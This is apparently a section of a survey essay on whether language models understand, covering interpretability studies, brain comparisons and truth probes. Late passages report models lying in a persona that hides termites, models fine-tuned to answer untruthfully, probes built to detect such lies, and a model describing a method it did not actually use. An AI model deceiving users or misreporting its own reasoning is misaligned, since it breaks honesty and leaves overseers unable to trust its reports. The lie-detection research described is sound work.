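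Keller and Eisenmann observe that we understand the chips a language model runs on, that the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and that engineers chose the objective. These facts don't give us all three levels, because the multiplications are the same for any two transformers of the same design, even if one produces only Finnish text and the other only plays chess. The procedure that distinguishes them is in the values of their weights, which nobody wrote. "It multiplies matrices" therefore describes how a transformer carries out the procedure it has learned, but doesn't identify that procedure.

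### A small transformer that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out such a procedure in full for a very small transformer. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 hours past a full turn.

The network had a single layer with four attention heads. It received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the next token. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero throughout training. Each epoch was one pass through the training pairs.

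The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others for thousands of epochs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed improvement "grokking".

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights uses rotation. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, in the form of a cosine and a sine. In the simplest version, neighbouring numbers are 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees apart. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of the number 7. To add the angles of a and b, the network multiplies cosines and sines:

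cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The network then scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

On this circle alone, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer, 7. The network therefore used five circles, with neighbouring numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and added up the scores. If the five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

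The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. When they kept only the parts of its output scores that belonged to the five circles, its average penalty fell by 70%. When they blocked the signals that carried the five circles to the output, the penalty rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

They also measured how much the network relied on the circles at different points in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, it memorised the training pairs without using the circles. The rotation method developed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although the network still did badly on new pairs. From then until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

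The description "a one-layer transformer trained to predict the token after the equals sign" was true of the network at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000. Its architecture, objective and training pairs had not changed, and it answered those pairs correctly both times. But it worked much like LOOK-UP at epoch 1,400 and much like EQUATION at epoch 14,000. Nobody could have told from the description which method it was using, or whether it would get a new pair right.

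Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never progressed beyond memorising. With enough training pairs, the change came without delay. A skeptic who suspects that a particular model has only memorised its answers may therefore be right, but needs evidence about that model.

The result is a modest proof of possibility. The network does one task, and in it "7" is connected only to the other numbers on the clock. Most people would not say the network understands addition in any rich sense. Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that large models use many more mechanisms on much harder tasks.

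Even similar networks can use different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could make it switch abruptly from the rotation method to a different one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that such methods are different ways of doing the same calculation, which turns two positions on circles into one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that a single algorithm underlies the different methods. If these two papers are right, whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how finely one describes the algorithmic level. Comparing a language model with a person is likely to raise the same difficulty.

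### Limits on computation

The architecture does limit how much a transformer can compute before each token. A model with 60 layers can do a great deal in parallel within each layer, but it always has 60 successive rounds of processing, whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or answers a hard sum.

Writing out intermediate steps gets around this, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. A hundred written tokens give the same model 6,000 rounds in sequence. Millière and Buckner cite proofs that intermediate steps let transformers solve inherently serial problems that they can't solve in a single pass.

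Suppose, for example, that a text lists a long series of swaps among five cups, and the task is to say which cup now hides the ball. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot do this in one pass for lists of every length. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, each step is easy.

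However, this bound concerns lists that can grow without limit. The network could in principle handle a list of 200 swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, which leaves 100 rearrangements, then combining those in pairs, and so on. Eight rounds reduce the list to a single rearrangement, and a model with dozens of layers has room for that. Whether it gets the answer right depends on what it has learned.

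These limits matter to anyone who equates understanding with ability, because a model can do things when it writes out its steps that it can't do when it must answer at once. They don't show that the model fails to understand. Few people can multiply 213 by 261 without paper, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand multiplication. But a model's written steps may not work the way a person's do, so a neat derivation is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. In some experiments, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

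The limit on serial computation has little direct bearing on stances, since a model can answer yes or no in a single pass. At most, it suggests that a model may arrive at an opinion only while writing if the opinion depends on weighing several considerations in turn. The model in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment arrived at its probability estimates this way.

Some theories of consciousness hold that experience requires feedback loops, or a "global workspace" that shares information among specialised parts of a system. Millière and Buckner report broad agreement, even among philosophers who think machines could be conscious, that transformers lack such features. If one of these theories is correct, the architecture is good evidence against experiential understanding. But the theories are disputed, and they have little bearing on whether a model can explain why a balloon drifts forward.

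### No lasting change from a conversation

The weights stay fixed during use, so the assistant's concession to the zookeeper can affect what it tells the next user only if the harness saves a note of it or the company later trains on the conversation. An assistant that promises to remember something after the conversation ends is wrong unless one of these happens.

Models can adapt within a conversation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives the example of a prompt with a few English sentences and their French translations, followed by another English sentence. The model continues the pattern by translating that sentence. Some would call this learning, but it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

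A model with fixed weights could still hold opinions, formed in training, that no conversation alters. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories, yet they keep many of the opinions they held before. But we expect that a good argument today can change what a person thinks tomorrow, and fixed weights rule this out for a model. They also make it harder for an assistant to be answerable for what it claimed yesterday.

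### "Attention" and "neural"

Cappelen and Dever criticise skeptics who start from low-level details for committing the "'Just an X' fallacy". Enthusiasts can make the reverse mistake of concluding that a neural network with attention must be something like a mind because minds have neurons and pay attention. Attention in a transformer is a weighted mix of vectors, the same kind of calculation as counting an exam for 60% of a grade and coursework for 40%. An artificial "neuron" adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, and it only loosely resembles a brain cell. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had neurons and attention heads even when it had only memorised its answers.

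A more technical version relies on the fact that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, which Keller and Eisenmann mention as one reason the networks are so hard to interpret. If understanding a subject amounts to computing some such function, a large enough network could do it. But this shows only that some setting of the weights would compute the function, and the one setting a trained network has may not be that one. The small network could have had weights that add by rotation from the beginning, but it took thousands of epochs of training to reach them.

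## What has been found inside the models

A trained network uses one of the many procedures its architecture allows, and researchers have to look inside it to find out which. Some philosophers and engineers think this is also how to decide whether the network understands anything.

### Why the inside might matter

In their view, right answers are evidence of understanding, but understanding itself is having the right kind of internal structure. For example, the small network that adds on a clock face could have memorised its training pairs or found a method. Testing it only on those pairs could not have shown which, but examining its weights could.

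In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, which Wittgenstein called "seeing connections". Someone who has learned a thousand separate facts about tides may be able to answer questions about each of them and still not understand tides. So for a language model, one should ask whether anything inside it connects what it has learned.

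We don't normally look inside people to check whether they understand language, because we assume that they are built much like us. Nobody can assume this about a language model, which answers the obvious objection that we never check people this way. What is inside a person could also change our judgment. If surgeons found a radio receiver through which somebody else had been dictating a fluent speaker's replies, her friends might well decide that she had never understood English. They would not conclude this if the surgeons found only that her brain was wired in a very unusual way.

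### Three conditions on a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a "representation". Philosophers usually ask for more. On the account that Millière and Buckner set out, an internal state represents something only if it meets three conditions:

- **Information.** The state reliably varies with the thing it is supposed to represent.
- **Use.** The system relies on this information, so that altering the state alters the system's behaviour to match.
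- **Error.** The state can be wrong about the thing.

Their example is grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should therefore give "are" a higher probability than "is". The question is whether something inside the model represents the subject as plural.

To test for information, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and record the activations in one layer. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart, and try it on new sentences. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each activation vector has two numbers, x and y, and that the probe learns this score:

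score = 2x − y

A positive score means plural and a negative one singular. If the vector after "The keys to the cabinet" is (1.5, 0.4), the score is 2.6, which the probe turns into a 93% probability of plural.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can erase the information by moving the vector along the probe's direction until the score is zero, which here gives (0.46, 0.92). The probe can then no longer tell singular from plural. When Lasri and colleagues did this kind of erasure in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree. Researchers can also push the vector twice as far, to (−0.58, 1.44), where the score is −2.6. If the model relies on this direction, it should then write "is".

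To test for error, researchers start with a mistake the model has made. Suppose the model is given "The key to the cabinets" and favours "are" as the next word. If the probe classifies the model's internal state as plural, the researchers change that state to singular and nothing else. If the model now favours "is", there is good reason to think it made the mistake because its internal state misrepresented the subject.

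Alternatively, the state may represent the number of the nearest noun, in which case it was right about "cabinets" and the mistake was using it to choose the verb. Checking more sentences helps, since a state that indicates a plural after "The keys to the cabinet" isn't tracking the nearest noun. But no probe can settle what a state is supposed to track. That takes a theory of the state's function, and the natural theory here is that training preserved the state because it helped the model match verbs to subjects. Number is an easy case because the subject is in the text. Butlin disagrees with Mollo and Millière about whether training can also give a state the function of tracking things outside the text.

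A stance would be harder to find in this way. Researchers could look for a state that varies with how favourably the model writes about zoos, and check whether changing it also changes the model's advice about where to leave one's savings. These tests would cover the first two conditions, information and use. It is less clear what it would mean for a disapproving state to be wrong, unless there are facts about what deserves disapproval. One might replace the third condition with a different one, such as a requirement that the state respond to reasons.

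### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a representation of something beyond grammar used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore alter many squares, but a transcript of the game lists only where each disc was placed.

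Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in about 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. After training, its top choice was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. They also trained a version on transcripts that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still chose legal moves in games that started that way, so it can't just have memorised transcripts.

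They then trained a probe for each square to read from the activations whether it was black, white or empty. Probes that only added up weighted activations did badly, while slightly more complex ones did well. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the simple probes also worked when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules depend on whose disc is whose, not on its colour.

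Both teams also changed the network's activations so that a probe would read a square differently, and the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues found that this worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so Othello-GPT could not have copied those predictions from any transcript.

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as an internal structure that mirrors the relations among things in a domain and that the system's success depends on. One can find some correspondence between almost any two complicated things, so a match between activations and a board is weak evidence until an intervention shows that the network relies on it. Othello-GPT meets this definition, but there is no evidence that it meets a stronger one, which would require it to try out moves on an imagined board to see where they lead. However,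 it learned from random games to predict legal moves rather than winning ones, so its training did not require planning.

### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

A later analysis of Othello-GPT suggested that the network has no single compact procedure for working out the board. It appears to have a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover a few squares and sometimes conflict. One rule might be that if a disc has just landed on A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, then the disc on B4 has probably been flipped. The network adds up the outputs of many such rules. A programmer would instead write one rule about trapped lines and apply it in every direction from every square.

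The earlier result still holds, because probes can still read the board and it still guides the moves. But the finding changes what one should expect of the network, since one rule for trapped lines would work on a larger board, whereas most rules about A4 and B4 wouldn't apply to the new squares.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for the same weakness in transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always produced legal turns and reached the destination. A network with a coherent map would also treat two routes to the same corner alike, because the same turns are possible from there. These networks often did not. When the researchers reconstructed the map that would best explain a network's directions, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have.

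The flaws in the map made the networks worse at handling detours. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of the turns, one network's success rate fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random drives handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random drives include more of the odd situations that a detour creates. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did much better on the researchers' coherence tests than one trained on championship games.

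In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues turned to planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict accurately where each planet would go next. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, on which the force between two bodies depends on their masses m and M and the distance r between them:

F = G · m · M / r²

The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the forces, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a nonsensical law, and a different one when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the mechanics an astronomer would use. This is a good example of what people mean when they say that prediction is not understanding.

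These networks are far smaller than commercial language models, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. They show that next-token training can produce a usable inner model of a domain, and that excellent predictions don't guarantee a coherent one. Neither result necessarily holds for a model trained on trillions of words, including street maps and physics textbooks.

### Features in language models

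Researchers don't know in advance what to probe for in a large language model. One method for finding out is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One that Beckmann and Queloz discuss responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only when that bridge was present, so it was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. When Templeton's team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, its reply was, "I am the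 Golden Gate Bridge." Another feature, for transport infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

The feature's responses to text and photographs are strong evidence that it carries information. The steering is weaker evidence than it looks that the model uses this information. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that it can change the output, but not how much the model relies on it in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. Switching the feature off and seeing what the model can no longer do would be closer to the erasure test for grammatical number.

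Other work has looked at how models keep facts apart. If a text says that Ann lives in Oslo and Bea lives in Lima, a model that only had features for two women and two cities couldn't say who lives where. Millière and Buckner describe research in which language models solved this by adding the same "binding" vector to a person and to what is true of her:

Ann + b1, Oslo + b1

Bea + b2, Lima + b2

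The model can then match Ann with Oslo because both carry b1. Mechanisms like this are relevant to an argument Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. They claimed that neural networks either could not explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", or could explain it only by implementing a system of symbols and rules. Binding vectors provide a way to recombine parts, but whether this amounts to implementing symbols is still in dispute.

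### Following one answer through the network

A single feature doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace whole paths through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute that computes with readable features, graphed which features influenced which on a single prompt, and tested the graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

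One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the word.

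The same study found that a "rabbit" feature was active before Claude began the second line of its couplet. To test whether the feature influenced the line or was only a by-product, the researchers suppressed it, and the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", Claude changed the earlier words of the line to lead up to "green", as one would expect if it had planned the ending.

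To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, which was not what had happened in the network. This example gives reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons are evidence of its reasoning.

These interventions are among the best evidence that a commercial language model does more than match surface patterns. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The substitute does not reproduce everything the model computes, and the graphs take the attention weights as given without explaining them. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so the path through Texas doesn't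 show that the model would work the same way for every city.

Other studies suggest that a general method and a shortcut can compete. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study of syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Language models had a circuit that worked whatever the argument was about, but other parts of the network could override it when a valid conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. This may help explain why models' judgments of an argument, like people's, depend partly on how believable the conclusion is. Finding a general circuit therefore isn't enough to predict that the model will use it.

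### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that skeptics who point to the heuristics and enthusiasts who point to the circuits are both right about part of what goes on in a language model. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sort of internal organisation. The last column of the table applies their distinction to the helium balloon.

| Kind of understanding | What the model has inside | For the balloon in the car |
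|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different descriptions of one thing | One feature for air pressure, however a text describes it |
| State of the world | Links between features that capture particular facts and keep up with changes | A link between helium and being lighter than air |
| Principled | A compact circuit in place of many separate facts | One mechanism that gives the right answer for accelerating, braking and turning |

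Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models are internally organised in a way that can support understanding. They also stress that the more sophisticated mechanisms do not replace the cruder ones. A model may have a feature for air pressure and still answer the balloon question from a memorised sentence. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanism produces a given answer than how much language models understand in general.

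This is a useful way to organise the evidence, but there is less of it further down the table. There is a great deal of evidence for features, while the clearest case of principled understanding is still the tiny network that learned to add by rotation. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 looks more like two shortcuts working together. Someone who thinks understanding needs principles could accept all the findings about the Golden Gate Bridge and still say that the model has only concepts.

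The framework also depends on the assumption that understanding consists in connecting things. If so, a feature that connects many descriptions of a bridge is a small piece of understanding. Searle would reject this assumption, however sophisticated the circuits turned out to be.

### Fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) tries to explain why many people wonder both how a system could do so well without understanding and how the same system could fail so badly if it understood anything. He argues that neural networks often have real but fractured understanding.

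On his account, a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, if stable principles connect that model to the target, and if the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. He borrows Dennett's test for a real pattern, so the model must compress the data, not just store them. Understanding then comes in degrees, from none in a system that has memorised its data to a lot in one whose compact model works in a wide range of conditions.

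Freeborn attributes the fractures to the way many networks compute. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network made only of such neurons and weighted sums produces a surface of flat patches joined at their edges. With enough patches, this surface can closely approximate a curved one.

We can see what this means with the falling object from the first section. EQUATION computes the distance in metres as 4.9t², where t is the time in seconds. A third program, PATCHES, could use two such neurons:

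d(t) = 4.9 · [max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, t − 1)]

PATCHES gives exactly the right distance after one second and after two. After 1.5 seconds it gives 12.3 metres instead of 11.0, an error that more neurons would reduce. But after ten seconds it gives 137 metres, while EQUATION gives 490. PATCHES is more than a table, because it gives a distance for every time and captures how the object speeds up. Still, nothing in it corresponds to squaring the time, so it goes badly wrong outside the range it was adjusted for.

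Freeborn argues that the understanding in such networks usually falls short of the scientific ideal in three respects. The network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the domain, it doesn't explicitly derive facts from more basic ones, and its knowledge consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. The taxi and planet networks fit this description well. Othello-GPT fits it in part, since researchers had to translate black and white into the network's own terms before they could read the board with simple probes.

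He deliberately treats language models separately. He thinks one has to ask first whether they understand the language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. The order matters because evidence about "keys" and "are" bears only on the first question.

Human understanding may not be fully unified either. Most people are surprised to learn that Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles, and we would still say that a taxi driver understands her city's streets if she knows them perfectly well but draws a terrible map of them. But she can find a way around a closed street, which the taxi networks often couldn't do. The fractures count against understanding when they make a system fail in cases that anyone who understood the subject could handle, and matter much less if they only make its inner map look odd.

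### Sentences in the brain

The human brain is the one system that everybody agrees can understand sentences, so some researchers compare it directly with language models. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, which they revised in 2026, asked whether the two represent the meaning of sentences in similar ways. (James Fodor, the first author, is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.)

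Most earlier comparisons used stories, in which passages with different meanings also contain different words, so a model could match brain activity just by tracking vocabulary. To prevent this, the researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Within a group, many sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence, usually four times, in a powerful brain scanner.

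For each of the 918 pairs of sentences within the six groups of 18, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They then measured how similar the same two sentences were in various computer models, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order of similarity in the model and the brain, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The main result for transformers was an average over five of them. In a separate part of the study, about 500 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

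| How the computer model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer vectors (average of five models) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of concepts and the relations between them | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent or place | 0.070 | 0.698 |

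The transformers matched brain activity better than the model that ignored word order, but worse than the two that explicitly encoded who did what to whom. They matched people's ratings better than the graph model, though they represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

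They add that transformers do have information about structure. When they asked GPT-4 how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. They also used GPT-4 to sort the words into roles for the model that matched the brain best, so a language model supplied the information that the transformer vectors seemed to lack. The five transformers in the main result included models built to produce a single vector for a sentence, which is a different task from answering questions about it.

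The correlations with brain activity were weak, at most 0.070, partly because brain scans are noisy. In comments that the journal published with *When word order matters*, a reviewer noted that one transformer did best when the comparison included every pair of sentences, and that the choice of similarity measure could turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The reviewer also worried that some of the correlation came from how the sentences looked on the screen. Fodor and colleagues found the same ranking of the four models after controlling for activity in visual areas.

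### Does it matter if a model is unlike the brain?

Other studies have found similarities between models and brains. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, mentions a 2021 study in which transformer vectors predicted nearly all the predictable brain activity in response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this result to how the researchers had split their data, and to the fact that each brain measurement tends to resemble the one before. Some studies have also found high correlations between brain activity and untrained transformers, which can hardly be due to a shared understanding of the text.

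Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to a 30-minute podcast, and found that deeper layers of a language model matched later responses in the brain, according to HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words*. Sigmalive's *Νέα μελέτη* ("New study") reports that the listeners were nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, that the models were GPT-2 and Llama 2, and that the correlation between layer depth and response timing reached 0.85 in one language region. The parallel concerns the order of the steps more than what happens in each.

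Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between a model and the brain can help narrow down hypotheses about a mechanism but does not identify the mechanism. Two systems may carry much the same information but compute with it differently. So similarity to the brain is weak evidence that a model understands as we do.

A mismatch between a model and brain scans is weak evidence too. In the study by Fodor and colleagues, people's ratings of sentence pairs surprisingly had almost no correlation with the brain scans when the pairs used similar words. The raters were native speakers who agreed closely with each other, and nobody doubts that they understood the sentences. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be partly due to the different tasks, since the raters compared pairs of sentences while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Whatever the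 reason, if the judgments of people who understood the sentences don't match the scans, a model's failure to match them can't show that it didn't understand.

Defining understanding as what human brains do with sentences seems arbitrary unless one already agrees with Searle that the brain's causal powers are essential to it. That definition would rule out a Martian who could discuss the cameraman and the director perfectly well but had a very different brain.

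The difference from the brain matters more for testing, because exams designed for people may miss the mistakes of a model that represents sentences differently. Fodor and colleagues' results suggest checking pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in who did what to whom.

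## Whether a model's beliefs and opinions hold steady

Suppose the user in the invented conversation asks the assistant about zoos again. If the assistant holds that most zoos should close, its answer should stay much the same when he rewords the question, asks it ten times, objects without giving a reason, or has spent the past hour discussing something else. Its advice on related questions should also be consistent with that opinion. We expect factual beliefs to be steady in the same ways. But a person who keeps an opinion whatever he learns is only stubborn, so a good test has to distinguish changes made in response to a reason from changes made without one.

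The easiest test is to repeat a question. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true, repeating the same prompt ten times per claim. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. It was right about 80% of the time, or 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

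The flips are weaker evidence of unsteadiness than they seem, because the decoding rule may pick answers at random, so the answers can vary even when the model's probabilities don't. If a model always gives "true" a probability of 50%, ten answers will split five to five about a quarter of the time. If it always gives "true" a probability of 90%, all ten answers will be the same only 35% of the time.

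Wording can change which question a model answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often when X was false. In much of their written reasoning, the models were checking whether X was true. Telling them not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. The study is about the user's beliefs, but the same confusion may arise when researchers ask a model about its own.

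### Four requirements for a belief

Researchers who want to know how confident a person is can pay her in a way that rewards honesty. If she announces a probability x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents if she says so, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They would look inside the model instead, for a state that marks sentences as true or false. To count as belief-like, the state should meet four requirements, each of which is a matter of degree:

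- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state to decide what to output.

A researcher could test whether a model uses its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" by pushing that state toward false and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that state.

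Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude claims like "humans have free will", although people would like to know what models think about them. Accuracy can't be checked for the claim that most zoos should close, either. Even on settled questions, the true answers tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may pick up one of those properties instead of truth.

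### Truth probes and the word "not"

That seems to have happened in 2023, when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements such as "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so whatever the probes were detecting did not meet the requirement of coherence.

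Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the model's activations. One points from false to true for every statement. The other points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. They write the activation vector for a statement as approximately

a = μ + τ · t(G) + τ · p · t(P)

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t(G), and t(P) is the one that depends on negation. As a made-up example, let μ be zero, t(G) be (1, 0) and t(P) be (0, 1).

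| Statement | Vector | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows may well learn to add the two numbers, which works perfectly for those rows but is useless for the others. If t(P) were twice as long, the same probe would get the negated statements backwards. A probe that also trains on negated statements can learn to use the first number alone.

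Bürger and colleagues found these two directions in several models, and the general one also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or". They then had a small Llama model play parts such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. Their probe distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truths with 94% accuracy, even though it had been trained only on simple factual statements. However, the prompt mentioned the termites, so the probe may have detected a conflict between the reply and the prompt.

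The direction that best tracks truth also varies by layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of one model, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction only about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe.

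Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether changing these directions changes the model's output. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran such a test on a truth direction they had found and got models to treat false statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein count this kind of result as evidence that a model uses such a direction, but note that nobody has comprehensive tests across different tasks.

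### What a truth probe reads

If a model answers truthfully throughout a probe's training, the probe could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separated them by using models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. In those contexts, probes in the middle layers usually still detected the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the false output. One would expect this result if the model were lying, but also if it had merely learned a rule for altering its answers.

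*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on personas that contradict facts, and reports that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly when statements appear in a chat. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that a model may represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a simulated conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information mostly stayed the same.

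The model's beliefs may have changed during those conversations, or the probe may detect what is true in the story so far, the way it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. If the beliefs belong to a character rather than the network, a change of character could also produce this result. Whichever explanation is right, a lie detector that works at the start of a conversation may fail later in it.

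In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal called "thought logging", a system that would track as many of an AI's beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes as possible over time, and ideally record the reasons and mechanisms behind them. No such log exists yet, and Chalmers notes that there isn't one for people either. In the zookeeper's conversation, a log might show whether the assistant had changed its mind or only wanted to avoid giving offence. Truth probes are only a small step toward this, since they classify sentences a researcher has already thought of and can't distinguish beliefs from desires.

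### Measuring confidence

Many researchers report how confident a model is in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think these researchers mean such reports literally. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence, and argue that even if models do, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Millière and Buckner summarise the objections to three such methods.

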